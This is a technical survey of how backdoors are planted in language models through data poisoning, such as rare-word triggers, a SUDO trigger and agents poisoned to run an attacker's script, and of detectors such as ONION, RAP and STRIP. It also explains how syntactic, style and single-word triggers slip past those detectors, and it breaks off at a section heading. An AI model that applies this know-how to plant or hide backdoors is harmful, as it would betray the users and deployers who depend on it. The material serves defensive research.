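# Black-box trojan detection in language models from losses, predictions and hidden representations

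## Backdoored language models and the two meanings of "black box"

A backdoor, or trojan, in a language model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an attacker's chosen behaviour when its input meets a certain condition. Security researchers call the condition the trigger and the behaviour the target. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or some other property of the text. The target can be a wrong label, a particular text or a harmful action. An input that contains the trigger is called poisoned, and an input without it is called clean. Backdoors are hard to detect because a backdoored model performs about as well as any other on clean inputs. Backdoor attacks on image classifiers appeared in 2017, and by 2019 researchers had extended them to text.

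### How a backdoor gets into a model

Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker who can change the training data picks some of the negative reviews, inserts the meaningless word "cf" into each, and changes their labels to positive. The company trains on the altered data without noticing. The classifier learns to judge reviews by their content, but also to call any review that contains "cf" positive. Anyone who knows this can add "cf" to a negative review to have it classified as positive.

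The same example runs through much of the early research. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, wrote the training of such a model as a single minimisation over two losses:

θ* = arg min_θ { E[L(f(x; θ), y)] + λ · E[L(f(t* + x; θ), y_T)] }

Here f is the model with parameters θ, x is a clean text with true label y, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The trigger is t*, the target label is y_T, and λ sets the weight of the attack. The first term is ordinary training. The second penalises the model when it doesn't assign the target label to a text containing the trigger. Because "cf" is rare in natural reviews, the model can make the second term small while barely increasing the first.

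The usual measure of such an attack is its attack success rate, the share of poisoned inputs on which the model produces the target. With "cf" as the trigger and "positive" as the target, Yang and colleagues reached 99.99% on Amazon reviews. The rate was still 99.56% when they inserted the trigger into strings of random words, so the rest of the text had almost no effect on the prediction once the trigger was present.

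According to *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), the first backdoor attack on a text classifier poisoned 3% of the training data and succeeded more than 99% of the time. Its trigger was a whole sentence; *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I watched this 3D movie". A single ordinary word can also be a trigger. In an example from *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021), a trojaned classifier labelled a hostile review negative with 91% confidence, but labelled it positive with 95% confidence after the word "screenplay" was inserted.

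Azizi and colleagues list several ways a user can end up with a backdoored model. The user may pay an outside firm to do the training, download a finished model from a public repository, or train on data from untrusted sources. In the first two cases, the user may never see the poisoned examples and so be unable to search the training set for suspicious words. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors either, since those with rare-word triggers such as "cf" can survive it.

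### Why accuracy tests miss it

The standard check on a classifier is its accuracy on examples held back from training. Those examples are clean, so the check measures only the first term of the formula above. Azizi and colleagues trained 240 trojaned and 240 clean classifiers for five tasks, from restaurant reviews to fake news, poisoning 10% of the training examples for the trojaned ones. Average accuracy on clean inputs differed between the two groups by less than 0.7 of a percentage point on every task. Average attack success rates ranged from 97.8% to 99.8%.

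Testing possible triggers by hand is impractical for all but the shortest. The restaurant-review task had a vocabulary of about 9,000 words, which gives more than 10^15 ordered phrases of four words, the longest triggers in the experiment. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out more generally, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that an evaluator limited to inputs and outputs has to guess which inputs are relevant, and that such tests have proved unreliable for finding backdoors.

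### How little poison a large model needs

A backdoor in a generative model can have a much wider range of target behaviors than one in a classifier, which can only return one of its labels. A generative model can return any text, and an agent built on one can act. Triggers have also become more varied. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count long text templates, themes and cues in another language as triggers, and recommend thinking of a trigger as a class of conditional patterns instead of a single string.

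Large models train on far more text than a film-review classifier, and for years researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). According to Anthropic's account of the study, the trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger.

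To tell gibberish from prose the team used perplexity, which recurs throughout this field. It is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to token w_i after the tokens before it, and n is the length of the text. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Predictable text scores low and random text scores high.

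One hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor in any model, but 250 did at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, but the smaller share did not weaken the attack. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate.

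The figure of 250 applies to one simple target, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More demanding targets seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden tool call (an unrequested use of an outside program) in a 4-billion-parameter model. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however little clean data was mixed in, and success became common only from about 1,000.

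Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agents produce a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. With about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the corpus) and an ordinary-looking trigger, a file path containing the word "anthropic", their largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. A rare string of punctuation was a weaker trigger. In single runs with that string, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents lowered the rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, so the backdoor survived but was unreliable. General benchmarks did not reveal these backdoors, just as accuracy tests do not reveal "cf". At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% after pretraining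 and the clean model 58.3%.

Getting the documents into a corpus takes effort but no special access. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that text posted in a web page's comments reaches the final training data. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the corpus must post on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting.

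### Judging the model and judging the input

Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor, usually before anyone relies on it. T-Miner, for example, labels a suspect classifier as clean or trojaned. Input-level detection methods, such as ONION and RAP, run while the model is in use and check whether a particular input carries a trigger.

The two tasks are hard for different reasons. Before deployment, the defender has no poisoned input to examine and must find evidence of a backdoor that nobody has yet triggered, but has time for a slow search and only needs to judge the model once. At run time, any trigger is in the text being checked, but the check has to run on every message, so the computation adds up. This is why Yang and colleagues stress that their method needs only two predictions per input. A user can discard or repair a model that fails the scan before deployment,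 but can respond to a run-time alarm by rejecting that input and keeping the model running.

### What the defender can reach

Methods also differ in how much access to the suspect model they need. They fall into four levels, each including all the access available at the previous one.

- Text access: the defender can send inputs and read the text or label that comes back, nothing more. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, need no more than this. They feed a model's answers back to it as new prompts and look for malicious output.
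- Probability access: the defender also sees the probabilities that the model gives to labels or next tokens. The scanner BAIT, which Hasan and Hossain describe, uses them to piece together the text that a backdoor would produce.
- Representation access: the defender also sees the vectors that the model computes in its hidden layers, the stages between input and output. The feature-based defence of *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) is an example.
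- Weight access: the defender holds the parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes, or alter the parameters themselves. T-Miner assumes this.

Access to the model is separate from access to data. Yang and colleagues assume the defender has a small set of clean, labelled examples, while Azizi and colleagues assume the defender has none and use nonsense text built from the model's vocabulary instead. For someone who has downloaded a model, a method that needs weights but no data may be more suitable than one that needs neither weights nor gradients but requires a thousand clean examples of the right kind.

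### Measuring a detector

An input-level detector's false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of poisoned inputs that it lets through as clean, and its false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags as poisoned. Yang and colleagues compute both rates only over inputs to which the model has given the label that the defender wants to protect, such as "not spam", because a successful attack would produce that label.

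Most detectors compute a suspicion score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the FAR and raises the FRR, so neither rate is informative alone. When triggers are rare, most flagged inputs can be harmless even if both rates are low. If 10 of 10,000 reviews carry a trigger, a detector with an FAR of 5% and an FRR of 1% will catch nine or ten of them and flag about a hundred harmless reviews.

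The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored input or model above a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is convenient for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a detector raises at the threshold used in practice.

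### The two senses of "black box"

Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) gave the first text detectors the name "black box" in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, a paper on backdoors in the widely used text model BERT. They criticized ONION, RAP and T-Miner as works that "treat the model as a blackbox" and build on "feature representation, prediction and loss". Each method uses one of these signals. ONION looks for words whose removal lowers the perplexity of the input, RAP checks how a prediction changes when an extra word is added, and T-Miner searches for outliers among hidden representations.

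Lyu and colleagues objected that nobody had studied how a trigger takes over a text model, and that without this knowledge the existing methods would be hard to carry over to new settings. Their own detector starts from the model's attention, the weights it uses to relate each word of a text to the others. Their objection is a little harsh on RAP, since Yang and colleagues do argue from the training objective that poisoned inputs should resist disturbance. But they predict only how the output will behave, not what happens between the layers.

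Computer security uses "black box" differently, to describe how much an attacker knows about a system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls an attack on machine learning black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most query it, white-box if the attacker knows everything about it, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Casper and colleagues apply these categories to auditors, who are in a similar position to a defender with a suspect model. A black-box detector in this sense works by queries alone.

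| Method | Evidence it reads | What it does with the suspect model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION, by Qi and colleagues | Perplexity of the input under a separate language model, GPT-2 | Nothing while it scores words | None for scoring |
| RAP, by Yang and colleagues | Change in the probability of the protected label | Rewrites the embedding (input vector) of one rare word, then compares two predictions | Weight access to prepare, probability access to run |
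| T-Miner, by Azizi and colleagues | Last-hidden-layer vectors of generated phrases | Passes gradients through it and records its activations | Weight access |

Lyu and colleagues classify ONION, RAP and T-Miner as black-box methods, but only ONION is black-box in the security sense. A customer who rents a model over the internet could use ONION to filter the model's inputs. Qi and colleagues tune ONION's threshold by checking the model's accuracy on clean examples, but text access is enough for that. The same customer could not prepare RAP as published and could not use T-Miner at all.

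Even within security, sources disagree about what counts as black-box access. NIST counts a model's confidence scores among the things a query may return. Casper and colleagues place sampling probabilities in the grey zone, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), on AI auditing, treats access to log-probabilities as distinct from black-box access. Hasan and Hossain apply the term both to BAIT, which needs the output distribution, and to their own method, which needs only text. From here on, this report uses "black-box detection" as Lyu and colleagues do, to mean detection without a theory of how the backdoor works inside the network, and states separately what access each method needs.

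## Loss values: finding words that do not fit

A rare word such as "cf" makes a convenient trigger, but it looks out of place in a film review. ONION, which Qi and colleagues released in 2020 and published in final form in November 2021, relies on this mismatch. At the time, almost all known attacks on text models inserted a word or sentence unrelated to its surroundings. ONION uses an ordinary language model to find such insertions and deletes them before the text reaches the classifier.

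### How ONION scores a word

The language model, GPT-2, first computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p_0. It then leaves out each word in turn and computes the perplexity of what remains, so that p_i is the perplexity without word i. The suspicion score of the word is the difference:

f_i = p_0 − p_i

A large positive score means the sentence reads much more naturally without the word. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes on the rest of the text, so a suspicious review still receives a label.

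In this example, which uses invented numbers, the review "The plot was cf slow and predictable" has a perplexity of 400. The table shows only four of its seven words.

| Word left out | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| plot | 430 | −30 |
| cf | 90 | 310 |
| slow | 380 | 20 |
| predictable | 410 | −10 |

At a threshold of 100, ONION deletes only "cf", and the classifier receives "The plot was slow and predictable". At a threshold of 0 it also deletes "slow", which is part of the evidence for the correct label. Qi and colleagues recommend 0 for a defender who has no clean examples to tune the threshold on.

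Real scores overlap more than these. In the film reviews that Qi and colleagues print, the triggers "mn" and "tq" score 148.78 and 211.49, but the trigger "mb" scores 86.88, slightly less than the harmless word "soccer" in another review, which scores 86.90. Any single threshold that deletes "mb" would therefore also delete "soccer".

Checking a text of l words requires l + 1 perplexity computations. Yang and colleagues estimate that each requires about as much compute as one BERT prediction, so checking a 200-word review takes about 200 times as much compute as classifying it.

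### The original experiments

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on film reviews (SST-2), tweets that may be offensive (OffensEval) and news items on four topics (AG News). They attacked a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and BERT, which they tested both straight after the poisoned training and after further training on clean data. Three of the five attacks inserted words that were rare, moderately common or very common, depending on the attack. The fourth, RIPPLES, inserted rare words and adjusted the training so that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. The fifth inserted a fixed sentence.

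ONION lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 88 percentage points, with an average of 56, and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.99 points. With the threshold at 0, which Qi and colleagues tried only on film reviews, it lowered attack success by an average of 57.6 points and accuracy by 2.15 points. They also compared ONION with BKI, an earlier defence that searches the training data for suspicious keywords. On film reviews, ONION lowered attack success by an average of 44 points, and BKI lowered it by 16.

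At these averages, many attacks still succeed. Qi and colleagues examined 912 film reviews poisoned with rare-word triggers to attack BERT. ONION failed to delete the trigger from 222 of them, and the attack succeeded on every one, whatever other words ONION deleted. On the other 690, the attack succeeded 18% of the time. The overall success rate was 38%, which may be enough for an attacker who can submit several reviews.

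ONION left 71% of the clean reviews untouched, and the classifier was right on 90.3% of these. It was right on 83.3% of the reviews that lost one word and 80.4% of those that lost two. Qi and colleagues conclude that the mistaken deletions have little effect on accuracy. The lower accuracy on shortened reviews casts some doubt on this, but the deletions may not be the cause, since reviews with unusual words may be harder to classify anyway.

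### What the score measures

Most of ONION's failures occur because its suspicion score doesn't depend on the suspect classifier. ONION would give "cf" the same score whether the classifier was clean or backdoored. A high score shows that a word is unusual under GPT-2, but not whether the classifier has a backdoor or would react to the word.

A natural sentence can serve as a trigger without containing any odd words. If an attacker inserts "I watched this 3D movie" into a review, removing one of its words usually makes the text less fluent, so none of them scores high. Yang and colleagues found that ONION missed about 99% of poisoned reviews with sentence triggers, against 3% to 8% of those with rare words. ONION did better in Qi and colleagues' earlier tests on BERT straight after poisoning, where it lowered the success rate of sentence triggers by 24 percentage points on film reviews and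 63 on news. The threshold may explain part of the gap, since Yang and colleagues allowed false alarms on only about 1% of clean texts, while Qi and colleagues' setting altered 29% of the clean film reviews.

Other triggers insert nothing. In a syntactic attack, the attacker rewrites a text to fit an unusual grammatical pattern. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "when it hits its mark, it's brilliant", a paraphrase of a longer review. The trigger is the order of the clauses, so there is no word to delete. In a style attack, the attacker rewrites the text in a particular style, such as that of the Bible. Zhu, Qin and colleagues, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), adapted ONION for use at training time and tested it on a film-review classifier. Attacks still worked 10% of the time with rare words, 82% with biblical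 style, 86% with syntax and nearly 100% with inserted sentences. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers are hard for ONION to stop.

The opposite error is to delete a rare word that belongs in the text. Insults are rare words, and toxicity classifiers depend on them. Yang and colleagues observed that ONION deleted the insults along with the triggers. The classifier then judged the posts inoffensive, so the attacker got the intended label even without the triggers. A clean classifier would make the same mistake on the shortened text.

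A similar problem seems to occur in question answering. When *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied ONION to Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points and attack success stayed above 90% in 10 of 16 settings. Some of the accuracy was probably lost because questions often depend on names, which are rare words too.

### Scoring with a masked language model

GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it. BERT can use the words on both sides, and Roh, Cheng and Fang (2022), in *MSDT*, built a variant of ONION on this ability. Their scorer hides one token of a sentence at a time, asks BERT for the probability of the hidden token, and adds up the logarithms:

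PLL(W) = Σ log P(w_t | all tokens of W except w_t)

MSDT computes the pseudo-log-likelihood of every version of a sentence with one token left out, then averages these scores. If the score without a token differs from the average by more than a threshold, MSDT deletes that token.

Roh and colleagues compared the two methods on BERT classifiers with rare-word triggers. MSDT lowered attack success by 78.0 points on AG News and by 84.0 on DBpedia, a dataset with ten topics, while ONION lowered it by 47.7 and 42.3. On film reviews, ONION was slightly better, at 84.4 points against 79.5. MSDT reduced accuracy on AG News by 11.33 points and ONION by only 0.44, which contradicts Roh and colleagues' conclusion that MSDT reduces accuracy less on the two topic datasets.

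MSDT is also slower if it computes every score in full. A sentence of 20 tokens has 20 shortened versions, each with 19 tokens to hide, so scoring it takes 380 predictions. MSDT still measures how unlikely a token is under a language model, so syntactic triggers remain a problem, which Roh and colleagues leave to future work.

### The suspect model's own loss

A defender who can observe the suspect model's own loss during training can find out more about what that model has learned. The best-known example comes from image classification. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. For each attack, they poisoned 10% of the images and recorded the average loss on clean and poisoned examples after each epoch, or pass through the training data. The loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones in all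 nine attacks, and in six it was almost zero after two epochs.

They attribute this to the trigger always predicting the same label, while clean images vary in difficulty. They argue that attackers cannot easily avoid it, because a trigger that is hard to learn produces a weak backdoor or requires more poisoned examples. *BackdoorBench* (2024) later found the same general pattern, but also reported cases of BadNets, one of the oldest attacks, in which the loss on poisoned examples was no lower than on clean ones.

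Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss does not work well. An average can hide poisoned examples whose loss is still high, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples left. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore changed the early phase of training to minimise

E[ sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ ]

where ℓ is the loss on one example and γ is a threshold, which they set at 0.5. When the loss on an example falls below 0.5, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. This holds clean examples near the threshold, while poisoned ones tend to escape below it because their loss falls so fast. At the end of this phase the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. It then trains the model to raise its loss on these while it continues to learn from the rest. Isolating 1% was enough to remove the backdoor even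 when half the data was poisoned.

The defender needs full control of the training for this, which rules the method out for anyone who downloads a finished model.

### Poisoned text can have high or low loss

Language models sometimes learn the main task before the trigger. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on poisoned film reviews and found that accuracy on clean reviews rose before the attack success rate did. By limiting how much the model could learn, they could stop it between these two stages. In one experiment, narrowing a bottleneck in the trainable part of the network from 32 dimensions to 4 reduced attack success from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

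Zhu and colleagues suggest that pre-training and a low learning rate explain the difference from *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. A pre-trained language model needs little further training to recognise a negative review, so the task may be easier to learn than the trigger. A pre-trained image classifier also learned the task before the trigger when the trigger was a small patch. Stopping training early did not help against a trigger blended into the whole image.

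If the model learns the trigger late, poisoned examples should have a high loss for part of the training. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports this for instruction-tuned models. The poisoned examples had wrong labels, or the attacker had chosen them to produce a high loss. Deleting the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss removed half of the poison. The loss must be measured at the right time, because all examples have a high loss early in training and the poisoned ones have a low loss later. An earlier study of sentiment classifiers, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), found that stopping training early gave moderate protection but lowered accuracy somewhat. It also tested manual inspection of the training texts with the highest perplexity, but finding most of the poison required reading a large part of the data.

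He and colleagues found something closer to the image results in BERT, with 20% of the training data poisoned. They scored each example by the average over epochs of

1 / (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. A probability of 0.99 scores 100 and a probability of 0.999 scores 1,000, so the formula magnifies small differences among confident predictions. The highest scores belonged mostly to poisoned examples. The large share of poison may be one reason for the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues, who found that doubling the share from 10% to 20% raised the success of a syntactic attack from 42% to 66%, even in a model with limited capacity.

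When He and colleagues deleted the film reviews that scored highest on confidence alone and retrained the model, an attack that inserts sentences succeeded only 4.1% of the time. An attack that replaces words with synonyms still succeeded 95.6% of the time after the same procedure, perhaps because the model takes longer to learn such triggers. SEEP therefore starts from only the top 1% of examples and searches for others with similar hidden representations, which lowered the synonym attack's success rate to 29.4%.

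He and colleagues also tested Anti-Backdoor Learning on text. The table gives the attack success rate that remained, in percent.

| Dataset | Rare words | Inserted sentence | Syntax | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 92.6 | 97.5 |
| OLID (offensive posts) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 99.5 | 99.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 0.0 | 98.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

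The method either removed the backdoor almost completely or did nothing useful, and the type of trigger does not predict which. It stopped the simple triggers on film reviews and the subtle ones on news. He et al. attribute another failure, at a lower poisoning rate, to the isolation step, which picked out the wrong examples. Such a mistake would explain the all-or-nothing results.

### Tests on large language models

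In a generative model, the loss also depends on how natural the target text is to the model. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack whose target text is a refusal. In the experiment, Llama-7B was fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random. This is probably because the model had already learned to refuse requests in its safety training, so the poisoned answers did not have unusually high loss.

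GradSentry uses the gradient of the loss instead of its value. For each example, Zhao and colleagues compute how training on it would change the model's output layer. The result is a matrix, and its singular values σ_1, σ_2, … show how strongly the change points in each of several independent directions. They convert the 16 largest values into shares, p_j = σ_j / Σσ, and calculate the normalised entropy:

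H = −Σ p_j log p_j / log 16

H is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned examples tended to have a higher H. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the model has to learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger from such an example. Their filter runs before fine-tuning and takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

Zhao and colleagues report that the filter found every poisoned example and reduced attack success to zero in all 16 settings where ONION had struggled. It also discarded many clean examples. On the WebQA dataset, their figures imply that just over half of the flagged examples were poisoned. Every attack had the same target, an invitation to click on a malicious link added to the answer. The tests therefore don't show whether the filter would catch attacks whose target is text the model is likely to produce anyway, such as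 a refusal.

More generally, scoring examples one at a time can underestimate what a model will learn from a dataset, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Homeopathic Learning*. They found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to create a backdoor alone, yet reliably create one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model work out which feature of the poisoned ones is the trigger. Loss and gradient scores both have this weakness. They can help a defender choose which examples to inspect or delete, but low scores throughout do not show that a dataset is safe.

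A defender who gets a finished model from someone else can usually rely only on perplexity, which can reveal an odd word in an input. To learn whether the model reacts to that word, the defender has to run the model with and without it.

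## Predictions: changing the input and watching the output

A strong trigger fixes a model's prediction almost regardless of the rest of the text. If a defender replaces some words in a film review or adds a new one, the probability of the predicted label should change when the review is clean but hardly move when it contains an active trigger. Several detectors test for this stability. Unlike ONION, they measure how the suspect model responds to a text, so in principle they can also catch a trigger sentence that reads naturally.

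### Why triggers withstand changes to the text

In the Amazon classifier described earlier, the trigger "cf" worked almost every time, even among random words. Yang and colleagues ran the same test on a second classifier, where the attacker had altered only the embedding (input vector) of "cf". The attack on this classifier succeeded at least 99.98% of the time with both random words and general sentences.

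They explain this by comparing backdoor training with adversarial training, a way of making models robust to small changes in their inputs. Each penalises a worst case:

adversarial training: max over small Δx of L(f(x + Δx), y)

backdoor training: max over all x of L(f(t* + x), y_T)

Adversarial training looks for the small disturbance Δx to a fixed text x that causes the highest loss. An attacker who wants the backdoor to work every time instead fixes the trigger t* and looks for the text x on which it works worst. Because the whole text then acts as the disturbance, the model learns to ignore very large changes around the trigger.

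This reasoning applies to attackers who want near-certain success. A backdoor that works only some of the time should be less stable and therefore harder to detect this way.

### STRIP: averaging over altered copies

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) first used this stability to detect poisoned images. It laid other pictures over an incoming image and checked whether the predicted class changed. Later that year, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to text and sound.

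For text, STRIP makes N copies of the input and replaces 70% of the words in each copy, choosing the positions at random. The new words come from other texts that the defender holds. STRIP picks the most distinctive words of those texts, measured by a standard score (TF-IDF) that is high for words frequent in one text but rare elsewhere. The suspect model then classifies every copy, and STRIP computes the average entropy of its predictions:

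H = −(1/N) · Σ_n Σ_i y_i,n · log₂ y_i,n

where y_i,n is the probability that the model gives to label i for copy n. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. A prediction of 60% positive and 40% negative has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two labels. A prediction of 99% to 1% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. If the average stays low although most of the words have changed, STRIP flags the input as poisoned.

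The defender sets the threshold using only clean texts. With 2,000 clean texts and an accepted FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 20th-lowest entropy among them. STRIP requires only access to the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean texts.

The formula measures uncertainty within each copy, not disagreement between copies. Suppose a model labels half of the copies positive and half negative, each with 99% confidence. Its prediction depends on the replaced words, but the average entropy is only 0.08 bits, so STRIP flags the text. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues found a few clean texts with extremely low entropy. These pushed the threshold so low that some triggers often went undetected at an FRR of 0.5% or 1%. Confident disagreement between copies may be one cause of the low entropy in these texts.

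Gao and colleagues tested text classifiers that judge film reviews or sort consumer complaints into ten categories. They used BiLSTMs ("LSTM" in the table) and a convolutional network (CNN), which examines short windows of words. The table shows the FAR in percent with 100 copies per text.

| Accepted FRR | Film reviews, LSTM | Complaints, LSTM | Complaints, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65 | 1.30 | 0.05 |
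| 3% | 2.05 | 3.50 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 7.10 | 19.6 | 6.10 |
| 0.5% | 19.9 | 36.9 | 13.1 |

The three FARs average 1.9% at an FRR of 3%, whereas the abstract reports 1.1%. A stricter limit on false alarms weakens the method considerably. The film-review results also depend on a refinement for tasks with two labels, which takes replacement words only from texts with the label opposite to the predicted one. Without this refinement, the FAR was 10.3% at an FRR of 3%.

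These attacks were unusually easy for STRIP to detect. The trigger for film reviews consisted of seven words scattered through a text of 100 words. When STRIP replaces 70% of the words, at least one of the seven remains in more than nine out of ten copies, but a single-word trigger would remain in only three out of ten. In copies without the trigger, the model's predictions become as uncertain as they are for a clean text. Replacing fewer words leaves the trigger in more copies, but then the predictions on clean texts barely change either.

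Gao and colleagues tried shorter triggers on the complaints. A one-word trigger succeeded only 69.86% of the time, while every longer one succeeded at least 97%, and the FAR fell as triggers grew longer. They conclude that an attacker can evade STRIP only by accepting a weaker attack. In BERT, however, a single rare word can make a very strong trigger, so an attacker can evade STRIP without weakening the attack.

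STRIP also assumes that the trigger works on any input. Gao and colleagues leave open how to detect a trigger that works only on texts of one class. Replacing most of the words in such a text could change its apparent class and stop the trigger from working.

### RAP: one added word and two predictions

RAP adds one specially prepared word to the text and measures how far the probability of the protected label drops. The word has to lower this probability moderately on clean texts and barely change it on poisoned ones. Because RAP removes nothing from the text, it cannot delete the trigger by accident.

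Yang and colleagues found it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find an existing word with such a controlled effect. Instead, they choose a rare word t̂ and rewrite its embedding. The other parameters stay as they are, so the model's behaviour on texts without that word does not change. Write p(x) for the probability of the protected label on text x, and d(x) for its drop when t̂ is added:

d(x) = p(x) − p(x + t̂)

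The embedding is the one that minimises

E{ λ · [c_low − d(x)]⁺ + [d(x) − c_up]⁺ }

where [z]⁺ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The average runs over clean texts with the protected label. The lower bound c_low is 0.1, the upper bound c_up is 0.3, and the weight λ is 1 by default. The table shows the loss for three possible effects of the word on the same review, with invented numbers.

| Probability before | Probability after | Drop | Loss |
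|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first effect is too weak to separate clean texts from poisoned ones, and the third is too strong because a word that disturbs clean texts that much might also overpower a trigger. The training uses no poisoned texts and relies on the backdoor to keep them stable.

The defender then records the drop for every clean text in the set. To accept false alarms on 1% of clean texts, the defender sets the threshold at the first percentile of these drops. If the threshold is negative, Yang and colleagues advise increasing λ and training the embedding again.

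At run time, the model classifies the text. If it predicts the protected label, the defender adds the word t̂ to the front, because BERT cuts off the end of long texts, and runs the model again. With a threshold of 0.08, a review whose probability of the protected label drops from 0.95 to 0.78 passes as clean, while one that drops from 0.99 to 0.98 counts as poisoned. This takes two predictions per text, compared with 21 for STRIP with 20 copies.

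### When a suitable word exists

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when a suitable disturbance exists. It covers models with two labels and rests on two main assumptions:

- The model classifies every clean text correctly and with some margin. The probability of the target label is at least σ_1 > 1/2 on texts with that label and at most σ_2 < 1/2 on the others.
- The trigger flips every input that the model would otherwise give the other label, including meaningless ones. The results with random words support this.

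The second assumption limits how steeply the target's probability can fall around a poisoned text. Let a be the highest probability of the target on poisoned texts, minus 1/4. Let b be half the margin, 1/2 − σ_2, divided by the steepest slope of the target's probability on clean texts with the other label. Moving one of these clean texts by a distance of up to b does not give it the target label, so by the second assumption the trigger must still work on the moved text. The slope around a poisoned text therefore cannot be steeper than a/b, because otherwise a step of length b could break the attack.

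Now let σ(δ) be the size of the smallest disturbance that lowers the probability by at least δ on every clean text with the target label. A suitable disturbance exists if, for some δ,

2a · σ(δ) / b < δ

The left-hand side is the most that this disturbance can lower the probability on a poisoned text. Any threshold between the two sides then perfectly separates poisoned texts from clean ones.

It is less certain that real models meet this condition. Yang and colleagues point to universal adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that flip a model's prediction on most inputs even though nobody planted them. Their existence suggests that a small disturbance can have a large effect on clean texts, but this support is indirect because it does not give values of σ(δ) and b for BERT. The proof also treats the added word as a small movement in a continuous space, whereas adding a word to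 the front of a review shifts the position of every other word. The theorem makes RAP plausible, but the main evidence for it is experimental.

### RAP, STRIP and ONION on the same attacks

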